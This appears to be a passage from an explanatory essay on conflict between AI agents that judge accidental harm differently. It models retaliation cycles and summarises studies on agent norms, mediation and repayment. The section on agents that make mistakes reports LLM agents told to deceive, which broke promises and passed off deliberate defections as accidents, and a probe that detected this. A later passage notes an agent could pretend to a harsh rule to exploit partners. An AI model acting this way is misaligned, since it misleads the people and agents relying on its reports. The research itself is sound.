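Now let two agents deal with each other for 100 rounds. In each round, each agent has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally doing the other a harm of size 1. The example makes four further assumptions:

- Both agents always know whether a harm was accidental.
- Retaliation is a deliberate harm of the same size, and the first retaliation comes in the same round as the accident.
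- An agent accepts a punishment that its own rule would have imposed, and treats any other deliberate harm as unprovoked.
- The agents don't forgive deliberate harms, exchange messages or consult anyone else.

Two agents that both judge harm by intent don't punish each other's accidents. If both judge by outcome instead, the harmed agent punishes each accident once, and the other accepts the punishment because it would have done the same.

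An intent-weigher does not punish an outcome-weigher for an accident, but an outcome-weigher does punish an intent-weigher for one. The intent-weigher believes accidents deserve no punishment, so it treats the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliates. The outcome-weigher considers the matter already settled, so it treats the retaliation as a new attack and responds in turn. Neither agent's rule provides a way to end this cycle.

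An agent that has learned from human judgements may not excuse another agent for punishing an accident, even if the other agent explains that it sincerely thinks accidents deserve punishment. People in the ten-society study did not excuse a man who sincerely believed it was right to hit someone.

The intent-weigher has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one accident in 100 rounds. The chance that it has had one by round k is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. Summing this over all 100 rounds gives the average number of rounds at or after its first accident, about 57.

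| Pair | Average accidents | Average deliberate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Two intent-weighers | 4 | 0 |
| Two outcome-weighers | 4 | 4 |
| One of each | 4 | About 57 |

The assumption that retaliation never ends greatly increases the time the mixed pair spends in conflict. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, an experiment on human vendettas, unjustified or ambiguous punishment started a vendetta about half the time, and vendettas lasted about four rounds on average. That average is somewhat too low, because 46 per cent of the vendettas stopped only when the game allowed no more punishment. If the agents' retaliation had a one-in-four chance of ending after each round, it would also last four rounds on average. A new accident could start it again, but the mixed pair would spend only about 7 of the 100 rounds in conflict.

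If the intent-weigher's accident rate were halved to 1 per cent and nothing else changed, there would still be 37 rounds of conflict. In this example, having a way to end the exchange reduces conflict more than halving that accident rate does.

Peace between two outcome-weighers also depends on the punished agent accepting its punishment. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies the other player's last move. According to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, a single mistake can send two tit-for-tat players into a series of retaliations that reduces their average payoff to that of two players who move at random. This can happen even though both players follow the same rule, because the rule doesn't distinguish a punishment from an attack.

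Game theorists have proposed more forgiving strategies, such as tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as much better than tit-for-tat at coping with errors. If the outcome-weigher retaliated only after accidents in two successive rounds, the chance of any conflict in 100 rounds would fall from 87 to about 4 per cent. But a partner who discovered this could do deliberate harm every other round without ever facing retaliation.

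Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that Forgiver, a strategy that punishes a defection once and then tries to restore cooperation, did well in simulations with errors. If the outcome-weigher used this strategy, the exchange would end after one accident, one punishment and one retaliation, even if the intent-weigher's rule stayed the same.

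### Agents with different norms

Researchers studied artificial agents with conflicting norms before language models became common in this field. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues considered agents that different companies train separately and that meet only after deployment. In their simplest game, each agent chooses B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent trained to maximise the total prefers B, and one trained to help whoever is worst off prefers S. Both aims are reasonable, but when these two agents meet, they may choose differently and get nothing.

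Agents trained on different aims cooperated much less well than agents trained on the same one. In a more complex coin-collecting game, an agent sometimes treated its partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was only following a different idea of fairness. These games had no accidental harms, but the intent-weigher in the 100-round example makes a similar error when it treats a punishment as an unprovoked attack.

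Language models already differ over whether a punishment is itself an offence. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short cases in which one person helps another or refuses to. Almost all the models condemned refusing to help someone with a good reputation, but they disagreed about refusing someone with a bad one. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to condemn any refusal, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to approve of refusing such people and disapprove of helping them. If two such models worked as agents, one might withhold help as a deserved punishment and the other might count this as a new wrong.

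Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone used the same model's norm. Llama 3.3's norm produced the most cooperation when everyone had the same opinion of each person, but almost none when opinions could differ. A norm that endorses punishment seems to sustain cooperation only when people agree about who deserves it. The researchers didn't put two models' norms in the same population. Developers have since replaced most of the models they tested.

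*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which Horiguchi and colleagues prompted language-model agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were punished in turn. Horiguchi and colleagues think this happened because the other agents saw punishing cheaters as "behavior that disrupted order".

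*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most directly gives agents different cultures. Three agents planning a festival were told to represent an East Asian community, a South Asian religious community and a modern Western one. One wanted a large performance at midday, for example, while another insisted on complete silence then. After each of ten rounds, a fourth agent summarised the discussion and scored from 0 to 10 how close the others were to agreement. In three runs where it only summarised and scored, the score occasionally passed 8 in one run and stayed near 5 in the other two. In three runs where it also proposed compromises, the scores rose quickly and settled between 9 and 10.

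The experiment had only six runs, and the agent that proposed the compromises also scored their success. The result is still plausible, because a third party can suggest a plan that neither side wants to be the first to offer. It isn't direct evidence about blame, since nobody in the experiment harmed anyone.

### Agents that make mistakes

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested accidents. Pairs of agents running Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the program reversed 10 per cent of their moves. An agent couldn't tell whether its partner had defected on purpose. In some games the agents could send each other messages.

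Neutral agents, which the researchers told only to maximise their own payoff, had a 9 per cent chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected when they could not exchange messages, and a 22 per cent chance when they could. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. Each agent then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperation. The two agents were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so agents can fall into lasting conflict without any difference in norms.

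Messages also helped dishonest agents. The researchers told some agents to deceive, and these broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate or passed off deliberate defections as accidents. Agents have a reason to claim accidents when their partners excuse them. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared orchard, adding messages raised the earnings of a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round, and lowered the earnings of each benevolent agent from 2.14 to 1.38.

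Messages between people have also had mixed effects. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let people state their intended moves in a game with errors. Most messages were honest. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating brought large gains and reduced it when the gains were small.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found a way to detect the deception. The agents' written reasoning didn't reveal which defections were deliberate, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated them from accidents perfectly. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in this analysis were accidents, so the classifier had few to learn from, and companies may not let rivals inspect their agents' internal activity. Even a perfect test would not stop the outcome-weigher from retaliating, because it does so when q = 1.

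The study varied the agents' honesty but not their rules about accidents. No published experiment seems to combine accidental harms with agents that have different intent discounts, so the 100-round example remains an untested calculation.

### Estimating the other agent's discount

An agent that weighs intent could, if it knew its partner punished all accidents, accept the punishment as the partner's ordinary rule. Over 100 rounds, it would be punished about twice for its own accidents and would overlook about two of its partner's. This is unequal, but much less harmful than 57 rounds of conflict.

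An agent cannot easily tell what rule its partner follows. For an accident of size 1, a partner that discounts accidents by 0.26 and is certain the harm was accidental would show condemnation of 0.74. A partner with a discount of 0.46 that is only half convinced would show almost the same, 0.77. The Yasawans' harsh ratings of accidents are ambiguous in the same way, since they could reflect either low weight on intent or doubt about what had happened. Evidence that the harm was accidental would reduce the second partner's condemnation but not the first's. The agent could therefore provide such evidence after its next accident and see whether the partner relents, but with a 2 per cent accident rate it would have to wait 50 rounds on average.

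An estimate made in one setting may also be wrong in another. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), language models negotiating sales and rentals reached agreement 52.5 per cent of the time in English and 77.3 per cent in Korean. If language has a similar effect on how models judge accidents, an agent would need a separate estimate for each language. Researchers have begun to test the more general skill of inferring cultural norms. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), a model achieves its goal only if it works out a character's unstated norms from their conversation and follows them.

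Stastny and colleagues tried a simple form of this remedy. They gave an agent a list of acceptable ideas of fairness. If its partner seemed to be following a different idea on the list, the agent drew a new one at random instead of punishing the partner. In the simple game with B and S, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists had no ideas in common.

The drawback is that a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible one. An agent that accepts either of two rules ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. A company could therefore give its agent a low discount for accidents, or have it pretend to have one, so that other agents accept its punishments while forgiving its accidents.

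### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

The agents, or the companies that run them, could agree on a rule before anything goes wrong. Either rule in the example would prevent the long conflict if both agents follow it. Forgiving accidents avoids the four punishments, but the agents must then establish what was accidental, and a dishonest agent could claim that deliberate harm was an accident. If they instead punish every accident once, they don't need to determine intent.

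Two companies should find it easiest to agree on a rule for accidents when neither knows whose agent will cause the next one. If one company's agent is known to be more accident-prone, that company gains more from forgiveness and the other gains more from punishment. Stastny and colleagues describe this kind of bargaining problem, in which both sides want a rule but prefer different ones.

A negotiated rule may also favour the side whose views are more common in the training text. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which two agents representing different cultures debated a conflict of values. They seemed to reach a consensus, but the minority agent had gradually moved towards the WEIRD position. The researchers attribute this to bias from the models' training. An agent acting for a community that expects payment after every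 accident might likewise end up agreeing to excuse accidents. The researchers' own procedure, in which agents repeatedly adjust the weights they give to different values, produced a more balanced result in the same example.

A mediator could help, as in the festival experiment. *CC-Mediation* (2026) provides test dialogues in which a model steps in when a cross-cultural conversation turns into a conflict. But a mediator that learned from the same text as the agents may share their bias.

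### Repaying without blame

The agents could instead follow a rule that whoever causes a harm pays for it at once, without admitting fault, much as Enga courts order compensation whatever the intent and American commanders offered condolence payments. Suppose that a repayment r reduces the harm from H to H − r. With H = 1 and T = 0.6, the outcome-weigher then holds back after a certain accident if

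(1 − r)(1 − 0.26) ≤ 0.6

Repaying 19 per cent of the harm is enough. If the agents can't tell whether the harm was accidental, repaying 40 per cent is enough for either of them, since 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Repayment can therefore work in some cases where proof of innocence would not.

For the same reason, an agent could harm its partner deliberately and settle the matter by repaying the loss. If the agent gains more from overwriting a booking than it has to repay, it will do so again. The Malagasy villagers expect anyone who breaks a bucket to replace it, but they also expect a fight if he kicked it on purpose. A rule of pure repayment would treat both cases the same.

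Simulations of human agreements suggest why some form of repair is needed. In a model from *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, players sometimes broke an agreement by mistake. When they could not apologise, the most successful strategies generally cooperated until the agreement failed and then took revenge.

The direct evidence from language models is mixed. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each agent could apologise and offer compensation before choosing its next move. Both agents in a pair ran the same model. The table covers the 30 cases per model in which one agent had exploited the other, so that the exploiter's penalty was 0 and its partner's was 10.

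| Model | Cases in which it paid | Average payment | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

When Claude apologised without paying, both agents cooperated in 9 of 16 cases, more often than when it paid. After Mistral paid, its partner cooperated only once. The agents chose whether to pay, so these figures don't show what effect payment had. The original harm was also deliberate, and repayment may work better after an accident. But the results suggest that a voluntary payment won't reliably end a conflict unless the recipient follows a rule that payment settles the matter.

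Pairs of different models might do worse than pairs of the same model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that most of the 16 models tested against one another cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

Automatic repayment also requires the victim to know whom to bill. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. The company can see the traffic but not which account is behind it. Operators could register their agents and post a deposit, but this would cost money and make the agents' activities easier to track. Someone would also need to verify claims, because a rule that pays for every loss rewards those who exaggerate.

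Finally, an agent has less reason to be careful if it bears little of the harm from its accidents. Suppose that checking each booking costs 0.01 a round and reduces the chance of an accident from 4 to 2 per cent. Each check then prevents an average harm of 0.02, which is more than it costs. But if partners forgive all accidents, the agent that checks loses 0.01 and gains nothing. If it must repay 19 per cent of each harm, a check saves it only 0.0038, and it gains from checking only if it must repay more than half. The smallest repayment that keeps the peace is therefore too small to make this agent careful, while full repayment would do both.

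Even full repayment encourages care only if the cost falls on whoever can change the agent's behaviour. If a company treats the payments as a routine expense and never adjusts the agent's instructions or training, the agent will keep overwriting bookings at the same rate.
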